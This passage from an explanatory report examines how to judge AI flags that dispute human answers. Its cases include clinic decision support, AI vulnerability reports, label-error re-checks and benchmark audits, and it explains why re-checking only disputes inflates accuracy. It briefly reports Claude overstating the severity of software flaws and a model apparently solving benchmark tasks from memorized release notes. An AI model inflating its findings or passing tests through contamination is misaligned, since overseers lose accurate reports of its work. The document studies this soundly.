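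Those visits only partly show who was right, because nobody visited the families whose calls the workers declined, and opening a case is another person's judgment. The corrected score can also be wrong, since it comes from the same model with the right inputs. The study shows that the workers' disagreements depended partly on the tool's errors, but for these reasons it doesn't measure flag precision or the true edge.

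The workers also had unusual advantages, since they heard the call, could look up the records that the software had misread, and had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that all of this helped. A person with the same records would find it harder to catch an AI that had read every fact correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion.

### An AI that checks clinicians' notes

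At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, the AI comments after the clinician writes something down. Michigan Public (2026) describes how a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest through her stethoscope, a possible sign of a heart defect. She said she would have missed it on any other day and credited the AI tool that double-checks her work. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

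The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the notes each time a clinician finished a section. It returned a green mark for no concern, a yellow one for advice the clinician could ignore, or a red alert that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing. In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it recorded alerts that no one saw. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) analyzed nearly 40,000 visits. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

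Among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts, the AI's first check gave a red alert in 45% to 50% of visits, and about 40% of visits still had one at the end. At first, the clinicians who could see the alerts did little better. Penda then made the tool faster, coached the staff and told each clinician how often they left alerts unresolved compared with colleagues. The share of their visits that ended with a red alert fell to 20%.

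That fall alone doesn't prove that care improved, because clinicians could have learned to write notes that satisfied the AI. So 108 outside physicians, who did not know about the tool, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. In the main period of the study, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about six fewer per 100 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about seven fewer) among clinicians with the tool. In the first month, before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could have been due to chance. These figures measure the effect of the whole system, including the coaching and the clinicians' choices about which alerts to follow. The median visit also took longer with the tool, about 16 minutes compared with 13 without it.

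Korom and colleagues also had AI models rate the visits. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings, and a 46.5% reduction in history-taking errors, compared with 31.8%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the larger figures may overstate the benefit, since notes revised in response to one OpenAI model may also get better ratings from another. But the models agreed with the physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with one another, so the gap may instead reflect noise in the physicians' ratings.

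The study comes closest to measuring flag precision when it compares visits by the color of the AI's last response. The table shows the share of visits in each color group in which physicians found an error of the same kind.

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests ordered | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
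| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

Physicians found a treatment error in about two-thirds of the visits where the AI gave a red alert on treatment. But they also found treatment errors in a third of the visits the AI had approved, so many of the flagged visits would have contained an error even if the AI had chosen them at random. The alert color did not predict errors in the choice of tests. The physicians did not record whether the errors they found were the ones the AI had named. They also often disagreed with each other about whether there was an error, which tends to make the difference in error rates between colors look smaller than it is.

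In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) describe a second experiment, which randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and in 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. These ratings don't measure flag precision, because an alert can give sensible advice when the clinician has made no mistake.

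The experts also judged how the clinicians responded to the advice. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases and partly or not at all in 805. The experts considered only 284 of the 1,000 responses justified. Even if all 284 were among the 805, at least 521 of those 805 responses (65%) were unjustified. By that standard, the AI was usually right when the two sides still disagreed. Some of the clinicians' complaints were fair, though. In the earlier study, one clinician said that the tool objected to injections even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

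Better decisions did not clearly make patients healthier. In the trial, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. The earlier study also found no significant difference. In a follow-up call, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better.

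The two kinds of result are compatible because most patients in primary care recover anyway. The reductions reported by Korom and colleagues imply that physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool, yet fewer than one in 20 of the patients who answered the call were still unwell. A flag can correctly identify a mistake that makes no difference within two weeks. How patients feel is also an imperfect test. Patients who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones, perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

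### AI reports of software flaws

Security researchers can more easily find out whether an AI is right, because they can often run the program and reproduce the flaw. Since late 2025 Anthropic has used its Claude models, including Claude Mythos Preview, to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, which are bugs an attacker could exploit. Here the human's answer is the existing code, which its developers presumably thought was safe, and each report from the AI is a flag. Outside security firms check many of the reports before Anthropic sends them to each program's maintainers.

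According to Anthropic (2026), the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November 2, 2026. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those. This rate measures flag precision directly, but only for the reviewed candidates, and Anthropic prioritizes those that seem most serious. The count of valid reports also includes flaws that someone else had already reported and ones the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, although patches take time. Maintainers had fixed 629 flaws by November 2.

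An earlier report, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), separates whether a flaw was real from how serious it was. By May 2026, reviewers had checked 1,752 reports that Mythos Preview rated as high or critical in severity. They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were high or critical. Nearly a third of the real flaws were therefore less serious than the AI had estimated. As in the insurer's audit, most flags pointed to a real mistake but often overstated its size.

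The optimizer's curse probably explains part of this, but the model may also overrate flaws of every kind. To tell these apart, reviewers would have to check a sample of the reports it rated low or medium and see how many deserved a higher rating.

Maintainers have judged Claude's reports more harshly than the security firms have. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger about five months into the project. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that severe. The ledger also listed 245 withdrawn reports and only 202 fixed ones, which made Garrity doubt the high rate of valid reports. The count of fixes may be too low, because Garrity found that the ledger didn't match Anthropic's own totals. Garrity also works for a company that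 sells vulnerability data.

How often AI scanners were wrong about curl, a widely used program for transferring data, depends heavily on whether reporting an ordinary bug rather than a vulnerability counts as a mistake. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, by curl's lead developer (Stenberg, 2026), reports that of Mythos's five findings, one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* classifies 45 findings from another AI scanning effort as five vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs and four reports that identified no bug.

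| Reports checked | Number | What counts as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reviewed by November 2026 | 6,376 | Real vulnerability, according to reviewers | 94% |
| Anthropic, rated high or critical, May 2026 | 1,752 | Real vulnerability | 91% |
| The same reports | 1,752 | Real and of high or critical severity | 62% |
| curl, OSS-Scanner | 45 | Real problem of any kind | 91% |
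| The same reports | 45 | Confirmed vulnerability | 11% |

The 11% was below the average for reports to curl in 2026. Stenberg wrote that AI tends to find problems no user has ever run into, which often makes the reports less important, and that curl might reconsider taking part. A maintainer has to spend time on every report, so reviewing flags can take more time than it is worth even when nearly all of them are correct.

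These percentages also leave out the flaws the AI missed. According to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, a later release of curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities that a community effort had found after Mythos reported one vulnerability. One of the 18 had been in the code for 25 years.

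## Expert re-checks of human answers that an AI disputes

Engineers can often settle a dispute about a software flaw by running the program, but many human answers can't be tested that way. No later event will show whether a sentence counts as an argument for the minimum wage, or whether a summary is faithful to its source article. AI researchers depend on huge numbers of such answers, called labels, to train and grade models, and they normally count a model as wrong when it disagrees with a label. Some researchers have instead asked experts to decide whether the model or the label was right.

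### A blind re-check of 640 labels

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) took 160 items from each of four datasets. Each item pairs a source text with a second text, such as a summary, and has a label for whether the second is factually consistent with the first. In one item, the source described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The second text was "She is the nominee in 2016," and the label was "inconsistent." The AI judged the two texts consistent, and the experts agreed.

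The study's AI was an ensemble of two language models, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, which each answered every question under four differently worded instructions. The researchers averaged the resulting probabilities and took the more likely label as the ensemble's answer. That answer differed from the existing label on 182 of the 640 items.

Two of the researchers then judged every disputed item without seeing the original label or the AI's. They worked separately, then discussed the items they disagreed on. Each item had only two possible answers, so either the original label or the AI's had to be right. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Nahum and colleagues report.

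| Dataset | Disputes | Label wrong | AI wrong | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 63 | 27 | 36 | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 55 | 34 | 21 | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 28 | 13 | 15 | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 36 | 10 | 26 | 28% |
| All four | 182 | 84 | 98 | 46% |

Replacing the labels with the AI's answers would have added 14 errors. Nobody re-checked the other 458 items, but they don't affect this count because the AI and the label give the same answer on each of them. Someone who took the AI's answers as the truth would instead have concluded that 28% of the labels were wrong and that switching to the AI would fix them all.

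Switching would have helped only on BEGIN, which had the worst labels. The experts found errors in 21% of BEGIN's labels but only 6% of PAWS's, and the AI's flags were more than twice as precise on BEGIN, as the theory predicts. VitaminC's labels were nearly as good as PAWS's, but the AI's flags were more precise on VitaminC because the AI made fewer mistakes there.

The experts were also fallible. Before their discussion, they agreed on 76% of the items they judged, and afterward they agreed on 93%. Most changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent," typically because one expert had noticed a contradiction that the other had missed, and there may be other contradictions that both missed.

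Cheaper judges could not have replaced the experts here. Nahum and colleagues also paid crowd workers with little training to label 400 of the items, with three workers per item. The workers agreed with one another barely more than expected by chance, and no more than chance on the disputed items.

### How precision changed with the AI's confidence

The probability the ensemble assigned to its answer measures how strongly it disagreed with the label. Nahum and colleagues found that the higher this probability was, the more often the disputed label was wrong. At lower confidence, the experts often sided with the label. When the ensemble was more than 95% confident, just over two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong.

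The human was therefore most likely to be wrong where the AI disagreed most strongly, and a reviewer with time for only a few items should have started with those. But a reviewer who read 95% confidence as a 95% chance that the human was wrong would have expected at most one false alarm in 20 and found nearly one in three.

This can happen even if the AI isn't overconfident, because its errors are concentrated among the disputes. Suppose it is right on exactly 97% of the items where it is 97% confident, and 6% of the labels on those items are wrong, independently of its mistakes. Flag precision is then only 67%. We therefore can't tell from the figure of two-thirds alone whether the AI is overconfident or the disputes were simply selected in a way that favors its errors.

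Nahum and colleagues found a similar pattern in SummEval, a collection of 1,600 computer-written summaries that both crowd workers and experts had rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities. They treated the crowd's ratings as the human answers and the experts' ratings as the truth. They counted a dispute only when the AI (this time GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash) and the crowd differed by more than one point, since a smaller difference may be a matter of taste. At every level of AI confidence, the AI's rating was closer to the experts' more often than the crowd's was, and this lead grew as the AI's confidence rose. The crowd's ratings had almost no correlation with the experts', which helps explain why even the AI's low-confidence disagreements were good signs of crowd errors.

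The trend also appeared when the researchers tested four models separately on the original items, but it was flatter for Mistral. Ranking flags by confidence may therefore work well with one model and poorly with another.

These results can't rule out the fall in precision that heavy-tailed errors would cause among the very largest gaps. An error on a yes-or-no label has only one size, so the data include nothing like an AI misreading $2,000 as $20,000. The researchers also split the disputes into groups of about equal size, apparently five, so the most confident group probably had only about 36. With so few disputes, the true precision in that group could plausibly be anywhere from about one-half to four-fifths, and a drop among the most confident handful would not be visible.

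The researchers also trained smaller models on data in which they had corrected for the AI's disputes, by either removing or reversing the disputed labels. Doing this only for high-confidence disputes improved the models by up to 4%, and the benefit shrank as the researchers lowered the confidence threshold. Reversing labels helps only where the AI is right more than half the time, and it was right in at most half of the 182 disputes in the re-check.

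### When the human and the AI are both wrong

If a question has more than two possible answers, finding a human mistake doesn't prove that the AI was right. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues, 2025) tested models on sentences that crowd workers had labeled as an argument for a proposal, an argument against it, or no argument. The researchers then reviewed every disputed label in a sample of 200 sentences about the minimum wage.

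| Model | Disputes | AI right | Label right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31 | 13 (41.9%) | 17 | 1 |
| o3-mini | 35 | 10 (28.6%) | 21 | 4 |

Between a quarter and a half of the models' supposed errors were therefore the annotators' errors. But replacing the labels with either model's answers would have made the dataset worse, by four sentences for GPT-4o and 11 for o3-mini. GPT-4o did better mainly because it answered "no argument" more often, which suited sentences whose meaning was unclear out of context. The sample covers one topic, and the researchers judged the answers themselves. They warn against calculating new accuracy scores for the models from these results, because nobody checked the sentences on which the model and the label agreed.

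Computer scientists searched for label errors automatically well before today's language models existed. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) applied a method called confident learning to ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. The method trains a model on the data and estimates how many labels are wrong. It then flags that many items, starting with those where the model's probability for another label most exceeds its probability for the existing one. This is the same procedure as sorting insurance claims by the size of the gap.

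Five crowd workers checked each flag, except in the two largest datasets, where they checked a random sample. On average, they confirmed 51% of the flags they checked. The rate ranged from 15% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 90% on AudioSet, a collection of sound clips. MNIST's labels are almost perfect, so most of the model's strong disagreements with them were its own mistakes.

Northcutt and colleagues counted a flag as confirmed if fewer than three of the five workers supported the original label. That is a looser standard than flag precision, which also requires the AI to be right. Of the flags checked in the nine datasets for which they give a breakdown, 49% were confirmed, but a majority of workers chose the model's label in only 23%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the figures were 54% and 26%. In the other confirmed flags, both labels fit, neither did, or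 the workers could not agree.

The false alarms included a close-up of part of an old sewing machine and a view of a runway from inside an airplane. Both had correct labels but were unusual examples of their kind.

Newer models also give wrong answers to questions that humans got wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions for testing AI. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check every question, whether or not an AI disputed it. The experts approved 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the other 689.

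The researchers then tested leading models on the text-only questions whose wording or official answer the experts had changed. The models scored between 8% and 20% on the original versions and between 43% and 52% on the corrected ones. So even where experts had found a human mistake, the AI gave the corrected answer only about half the time. These scores may overstate the AI's accuracy, because the experts could consult answers that AI models had proposed. The experts had also rewritten some questions, so in those cases the model was no longer answering the question it had originally disputed.

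After the experts repaired questions with faulty wording, the models' average confidence on those questions also rose, by 2 to 11 points depending on the model. A reviewer who looks only at an AI's most confident disagreements will therefore tend to miss ambiguous or incomplete questions, because those are more likely to turn up where the AI is unsure.

### Errors in published papers

An AI can reach higher precision when it chooses what to dispute. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to search 2,500 published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables. One run of the model listed possible mistakes, and a second removed those it judged false. To measure precision, the researchers drew 60 papers at random from those in which the AI had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake. They checked all 316 flags in those papers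 and confirmed 263, or 83%. One paper had given a dataset's size as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million.

GPT-5 did not have to flag a passage when its confidence was low, whereas the ensemble in the study by Nahum and colleagues had to answer every item. Each flag also gives a location in the paper and a reason, which makes a false alarm easier to recognize. But the judges, who had also built the tool, read the AI's argument before deciding, and a persuasive wrong argument may have convinced them.

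Unlike Claude with software flaws, the AI did not exaggerate how serious the mistakes were. It rated 76 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as potentially serious. The researchers rated 86 that way, including 62 of the AI's 76. These figures exclude the 53 false alarms, so they don't show whether the flags the AI considered serious were more or less likely to be correct than its other flags.

The AI had high precision but still missed many mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues inserted 90 errors into copies of papers by members of their team, and the AI found 60% of the errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system could have scored well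 by objecting to every sentence.

### Tests that reject correct code

In programming benchmarks, the human's answer is a set of tests used to judge whether an AI's code is correct. An AI in effect disputes that answer when its code fails the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task, and another team re-checked any problem they found. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name, so correct code could fail.

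Disputes may also miss some human errors, because an AI that has memorized a human's wrong answer can agree with it. The review found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve as written. In one of them, the model's reasoning included details from the software's release notes that were not in the task, which suggests that it had seen them in training.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter read the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of 731 tasks as probably broken. A researcher working with AI agents confirmed 200 of the flagged tasks (70%). Five engineers separately reviewed each of the same flagged tasks, and their judgments confirmed 249 (87%). The engineers formed their own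 opinions before reading the AI's analysis, but could use it in their final ratings.

Some of these flaws would have favored the AI. For about 69 tasks, the problem the engineers chose most often was that the tests were too weak to reject incomplete code. OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome, because it can attribute its models' failures to broken tests.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, look for questions with odd patterns of results across many models instead of relying on any single one. An example is a question that generally strong models tend to get wrong and weaker ones get right. Experts reviewed the most suspicious questions in nine benchmarks and confirmed that up to 84% were faulty. That figure is the best of several results, so it probably overstates how well the method would do on a new benchmark. In GSM8K, a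 set of school math problems, earlier reviewers had identified 88 faulty questions out of 997. The method placed many of these near the top of its ranking and far fewer lower down.

### Comparing the re-checks

The percentages in these studies measure different things. In the table, "AI right" is flag precision, while "human wrong" means only that the judges found a mistake or defect in the human's work.

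| Study | How cases were chosen | Who judged | Share confirmed | Precision as disagreement grew stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | Widest margins between the model's label and the existing one | Five crowd workers per item | Human wrong: 51%; AI right: 23% (nine datasets) | Not reported |
| Nahum and colleagues | Every dispute in 640 items | Two of the researchers, who saw neither label | AI right: 46% (28% to 62% by dataset) | Rose to just over two-thirds |
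| Pietroń and colleagues | Every dispute in 200 sentences | The researchers | AI right: 29% and 42% | Not reported |
| Truong and colleagues | Oddest patterns of results across many models | Subject experts | Human wrong: up to 84% | Rose on GSM8K |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Every flag in 60 papers with a flag rated serious | The researchers, who saw the AI's reasons | Human wrong: 83% | Not reported |
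| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently | At least six engineers per task | Human wrong: 59% | Not reported |
| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro | 286 tasks flagged by an automated filter | A researcher with AI agents; five engineers per task | Human wrong: 70%; 87% | Not reported |

A list of flags can help reviewers find mistakes even when its precision is low. Only 15 of the 100 flags on MNIST were real errors, but finding those 15 by reading labels at random could have meant checking most of the 10,000 images. On BEGIN, 62% of the flags were real errors, but so were at least 21% of all the labels, so checking flags found errors at most three times as often as checking a random sample would. The MNIST flags saved a reviewer far more work, although accepting the model's label on all 100 would have introduced many more errors than it fixed.

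## Why re-checking only the disputed cases misleads, and how to sample instead

In most of these re-checks, experts looked only at cases where the AI and the human disagreed. This is an efficient way to find mistakes, and it is enough to measure flag precision. But it can't show how accurate the AI is, because it misses cases where both gave the same wrong answer. Medical laboratories argued about this problem in the 1990s, when the results of new genetic tests for infections repeatedly differed from those of older methods that also made mistakes.

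### Discrepant analysis

A test's *sensitivity* is the share of infected people who test positive, and its *specificity* is the share of uninfected people who test negative. To calculate either, a laboratory has to know who is infected. If it has only an older, imperfect test to compare with, it will count some of the old test's mistakes as errors by the new one. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) cites a hypothetical test whose sensitivity would appear to be 67% when it is really 98%.

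Laboratories adopted *discrepant analysis* to fix this. They run both tests on every specimen and use a third, better test only where the first two disagree. Wherever the third test contradicts the old one, they correct the old result, then recalculate the new test's sensitivity and specificity against the corrected results.

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) draft *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2003) includes a worked example with 220 patients, 51 of whom have the disease.

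| New test | Old test | Patients | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The tests disagree on nine patients, and a perfect third test agrees with the new one on eight of them. After the corrections, the new test matches the record for 219 of the 220 patients, but it is right about only 212 of those 219. On the other seven, both tests gave the same wrong result, so no one re-checked them.

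| | Compared with the old test | After discrepant analysis | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |

The corrections brought the specificity estimate closer to its true value, but they raised the sensitivity estimate from about 5 points too high to about 12 points too high.

Even a worthless third test makes the new test look better. The FDA noted in its draft that settling the disputes with a coin toss would raise the new test's apparent agreement with the record. A toss that matches the new test turns an apparent error into a success, while a toss that matches the old test leaves the record unchanged. Only re-checking the agreements could lower the new test's score, and they are not re-checked. With the FDA's nine disputes, if half the tosses matched each test, sensitivity would rise from 90.9% to about 95.5%, and specificity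 from 97.2% to about 98.6%.

With a reliable third test, the disputes show which of the two tests is better. The new test was right in eight disputes and wrong in one, so it made seven fewer mistakes than the old test. But the disputes don't show how many mistakes each test made in total, because they leave out the cases both tests got wrong. Among the disputes alone, the old test made eight times as many mistakes as the new one. Adding the seven shared mistakes to each count gives 15 for the old test and eight for the new one, so the old test made less than twice as many overall.

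### The dispute over the method

Alula Hadgu criticized discrepant analysis in a 1997 paper and again in a 1999 paper whose title calls it "a biased and an unscientific method". Lipman and Astles also found, in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998), that the method usually overstates a test's performance.

Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, partly defended re-checking only the disputed cases by comparing it with what a laboratory would otherwise do, which was to trust the old test. For genetic tests for chlamydia, with cell culture as the old test, they concluded that the bias in specificity was small and generally less than the bias from relying on culture alone. The accuracy of the sensitivity estimate depended critically on whether culture ever gave false positives.

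This is because the version they studied re-checks only specimens that are positive on the new test and negative on culture. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people are infected, and culture wrongly calls 1% of the other 950 positive. That adds nine or ten false infections to at most 50 real ones. If the new test correctly calls the uninfected people negative, nobody re-checks them, and the laboratory counts them as infections that the new test missed. A similar number of errors would hardly change specificity, because the laboratory calculates it over about 950 people.

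Discrepant analysis always gives a higher sensitivity and specificity than the uncorrected comparison, but Hawkins and colleagues showed that either method's figures may be closer to the truth. In the FDA's example, the uncorrected sensitivity was closer. In a hypothetical example from Hawkins and colleagues, the true sensitivity was 95.6%. The uncorrected comparison gave 90%, while re-checking every dispute would have given 98.6%, which is closer.

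The FDA's final, nonbinding guidance (2007) tells test makers not to use results altered by discrepant analysis when they estimate sensitivity or specificity. The FDA wrote that it knew of no valid way to estimate either figure from the disputes alone, even with a perfect third test. It also warned that repeating the new or old test on the disputed specimens provides no useful information about performance. Some test makers now investigate disputes without changing the scores. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) describes extra genetic testing on disputed specimens, but its performance figures come from the original comparison.

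### The same design in AI evaluation

Nahum and colleagues corrected their four text datasets in the same way, using the experts' answer where the AI disputed a label and keeping the original label unchecked where the AI agreed with it. They then scored nine models against both the original and the corrected labels. With the corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, and its score for ranking consistent texts above inconsistent ones rose from 0.81 to 0.93. The second increase is the basis for their statement that language models may perform up to 15% better than reported.

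Re-checking only the disputes could only raise the ensemble's measured accuracy. The ensemble agreed with 458 of the 640 original labels, or 72%. The experts sided with it on 84 disputes, which brings the total to 542, or 85%. That total counts all 458 agreements as correct. If the ensemble's mistakes and the labels' mistakes were independent, we would expect about 20 of the 458 to be shared mistakes, which would lower the ensemble's accuracy to about 82%. Texts that confuse both people and models would lower it further.

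The original scores were still probably too low. For the ensemble's true accuracy to be only 72%, nearly one in five of the agreements (84 of 458) would have to be wrong. The size of the improvement is uncertain, but the comparison between the ensemble and the labels holds if the experts were right, because a shared mistake counts equally against both.

The ranking of the models is less reliable. After the correction, GPT-4 rose from third to first and PaLM 2 from sixth to third, and both were part of the ensemble. Two smaller models trained on the original labels scored lower on the ranking measure, and one of them fell from second to eighth. That may be fair, since these models could have learned the labels' mistakes. But the corrected labels also favor models that make the same mistakes as the ensemble. When the ensemble and the original label share a mistake, it stays in the corrected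 labels, so a model that repeats it gets credit and even a better model loses a point for avoiding it.

OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified has a similar limit. Its engineers examined only the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, so their results can't show how many of the other 362 tasks have tests that accept wrong code.

### Checking a sample of the agreements

An auditor can avoid the problem by re-checking some agreements as well. The FDA accepts either a random sample of all cases, or every dispute plus a random sample of the agreements. A reviewer with limited time can also re-check a sample of the disputes instead of all of them.

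1. Divide the cases into disputes and agreements before anyone looks for the right answers.
2. Choose a chance of selection for each group, draw the cases at random, and record the chance for each case.
3. Have a judge find the right answer for every case drawn.
4. Weight each case by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that a case with a 1-in-40 chance counts as 40 cases.

The last step is inverse probability weighting, which Bansak and colleagues also used for refugee placements. Without it, the usual accuracy formulas give wrong answers, because disputes make up a far larger share of the re-checked cases than of the full set.

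Suppose the insurer's adjusters and its AI have each decided whether 10,000 damaged cars are worth repairing, and they disagree on 400. Reviewers re-check 200 of the disputes and 240 of the agreements. They find that the AI was wrong in 70 of the disputes and the adjuster in 130, and that both were wrong in six of the agreements.

| Group | Claims | Re-checked | Weight | AI's mistakes found | AI's mistakes, estimated | Adjusters' mistakes found | Adjusters' mistakes, estimated |
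|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 400 | 200 | 2 | 70 | 140 | 130 | 260 |
| Agreements | 9,600 | 240 | 40 | 6 | 240 | 6 | 240 |
| Total | 10,000 | 440 | | 76 | 380 | 136 | 500 |

The AI is therefore wrong on about 3.8% of claims and the adjusters on about 5.0%. Checking only the disputes and assuming that every agreement was correct would have given 1.4% and 2.6%. Switching to the AI removes 120 mistakes by either calculation, but that is 24% of the adjusters' mistakes rather than the 46% estimated by discrepant analysis. Leaving out the weights would give an even worse estimate of the AI's error rate, 17% (76 mistakes in 440 claims).

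Each shared mistake that the reviewers find adds 40 to the estimate, so the estimate depends heavily on chance. They found six among 240, so the true number of shared mistakes could plausibly be anywhere from about 90 to 510. Even if they had found none, there could still be about 120.

Sampling can nonetheless save a lot of work. In a hypothetical example from Hawkins and colleagues, a laboratory has tested 3,000 specimens with both the old and the new test. It re-checks 200 specimens from each of the four combinations of results, 800 in all, and estimates the new test's sensitivity to within about 1.4 points. A simple random sample would have needed about 1,450 re-checks for the same precision. But the FDA warned in its draft that the required sample is sometimes so large that it would be simpler to re-check everything.

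### Dividing the budget

The best split between disputes and agreements depends on what the auditor wants to know. The table compares three ways of dividing the insurer's 440 re-checks, assuming the true rates match the estimates above. The AI's estimated total is 380 mistakes, 120 fewer than the adjusters'.

| Disputes re-checked | Agreements re-checked | Margin of error, AI's total mistakes | Margin of error, AI's lead |
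|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | ±463 | 0 |
| 200 | 240 | ±188 | ±37 |
| 50 | 390 | ±154 | ±99 |

Re-checking every dispute is enough to show whether the AI or the humans made fewer mistakes, because agreements don't affect that comparison. But it leaves the AI's error rate almost unknown. The best split for estimating that rate is close to the last row, with almost nine in ten re-checks going to agreements. This split follows Jerzy Neyman's 1934 rule that each group should be sampled in proportion to its size multiplied by how much its cases vary. Agreements get most of the re-checks because there are 24 times as many of them as disputes, even though any one agreement is unlikely to be wrong.

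If the answers are numbers, the human and the AI will rarely match exactly. The auditor can then group cases by the size of the gap between the two answers and sample from these groups, including the one with the smallest gaps, because errors that the human and the AI share produce small gaps. The auditor can also use this sample to estimate the error share λ, which is needed for shrinkage.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows how badly a one-sided check can mislead in real data. A 7-billion-parameter language model had labeled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. The usual check is to read some of the postings labeled remote and count how many really are. The model would have passed easily, because it wrongly labeled fewer than 1% of on-site jobs as remote. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and within groups of similar postings, the ones it missed paid about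 8% more than the ones it caught. The model tended to catch short postings that mentioned remote work at the top and miss long ones that mentioned it once, and employers write longer postings for better-paid jobs.

A researcher who used the model's labels would have estimated that remote jobs pay about 9% more than comparable on-site jobs. After Farahat corrected the labels with an audit of both groups, the estimate rose to about 15%. Removing the misses eliminated the bias, but removing the false positives did not change it. Labeling more data with the same model would not have reduced the bias.

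Checking for missed remote jobs took the most work. The model had labeled most postings as not remote, and each one read from that group could represent 300 postings. Most of the remaining uncertainty came from the largest part of that group. Farahat therefore divided the postings by how likely the model was to label them remote, given other facts about the job, and sampled more heavily where missed remote jobs were most likely.

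Many of the errors share a cause, but that is specific to this model and dataset. Farahat also shows that if the errors are random and remote jobs are rare, false positives do more harm than misses. An auditor can check a small pilot sample from both groups to find out which kind of error matters more.

### Choosing the judge

A judge who can see which answer came from the AI may be swayed by it. Nahum and colleagues hid both answers from their experts, but every item the experts saw was a dispute. If the sample also includes items where the AI and the human agreed, the judge can't assume that somebody has already made a mistake.

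Other facts in a record can also sway a judge. When a person judged which of Farahat's job postings were remote, the relationship between their answers and pay was about three times as steep with the salary visible as with it hidden. Farahat calls this suggestive but not conclusive. But hiding such facts can remove evidence. In 6% to 12% of postings, deleting every sentence that mentioned pay would also have deleted the reference to remote work.

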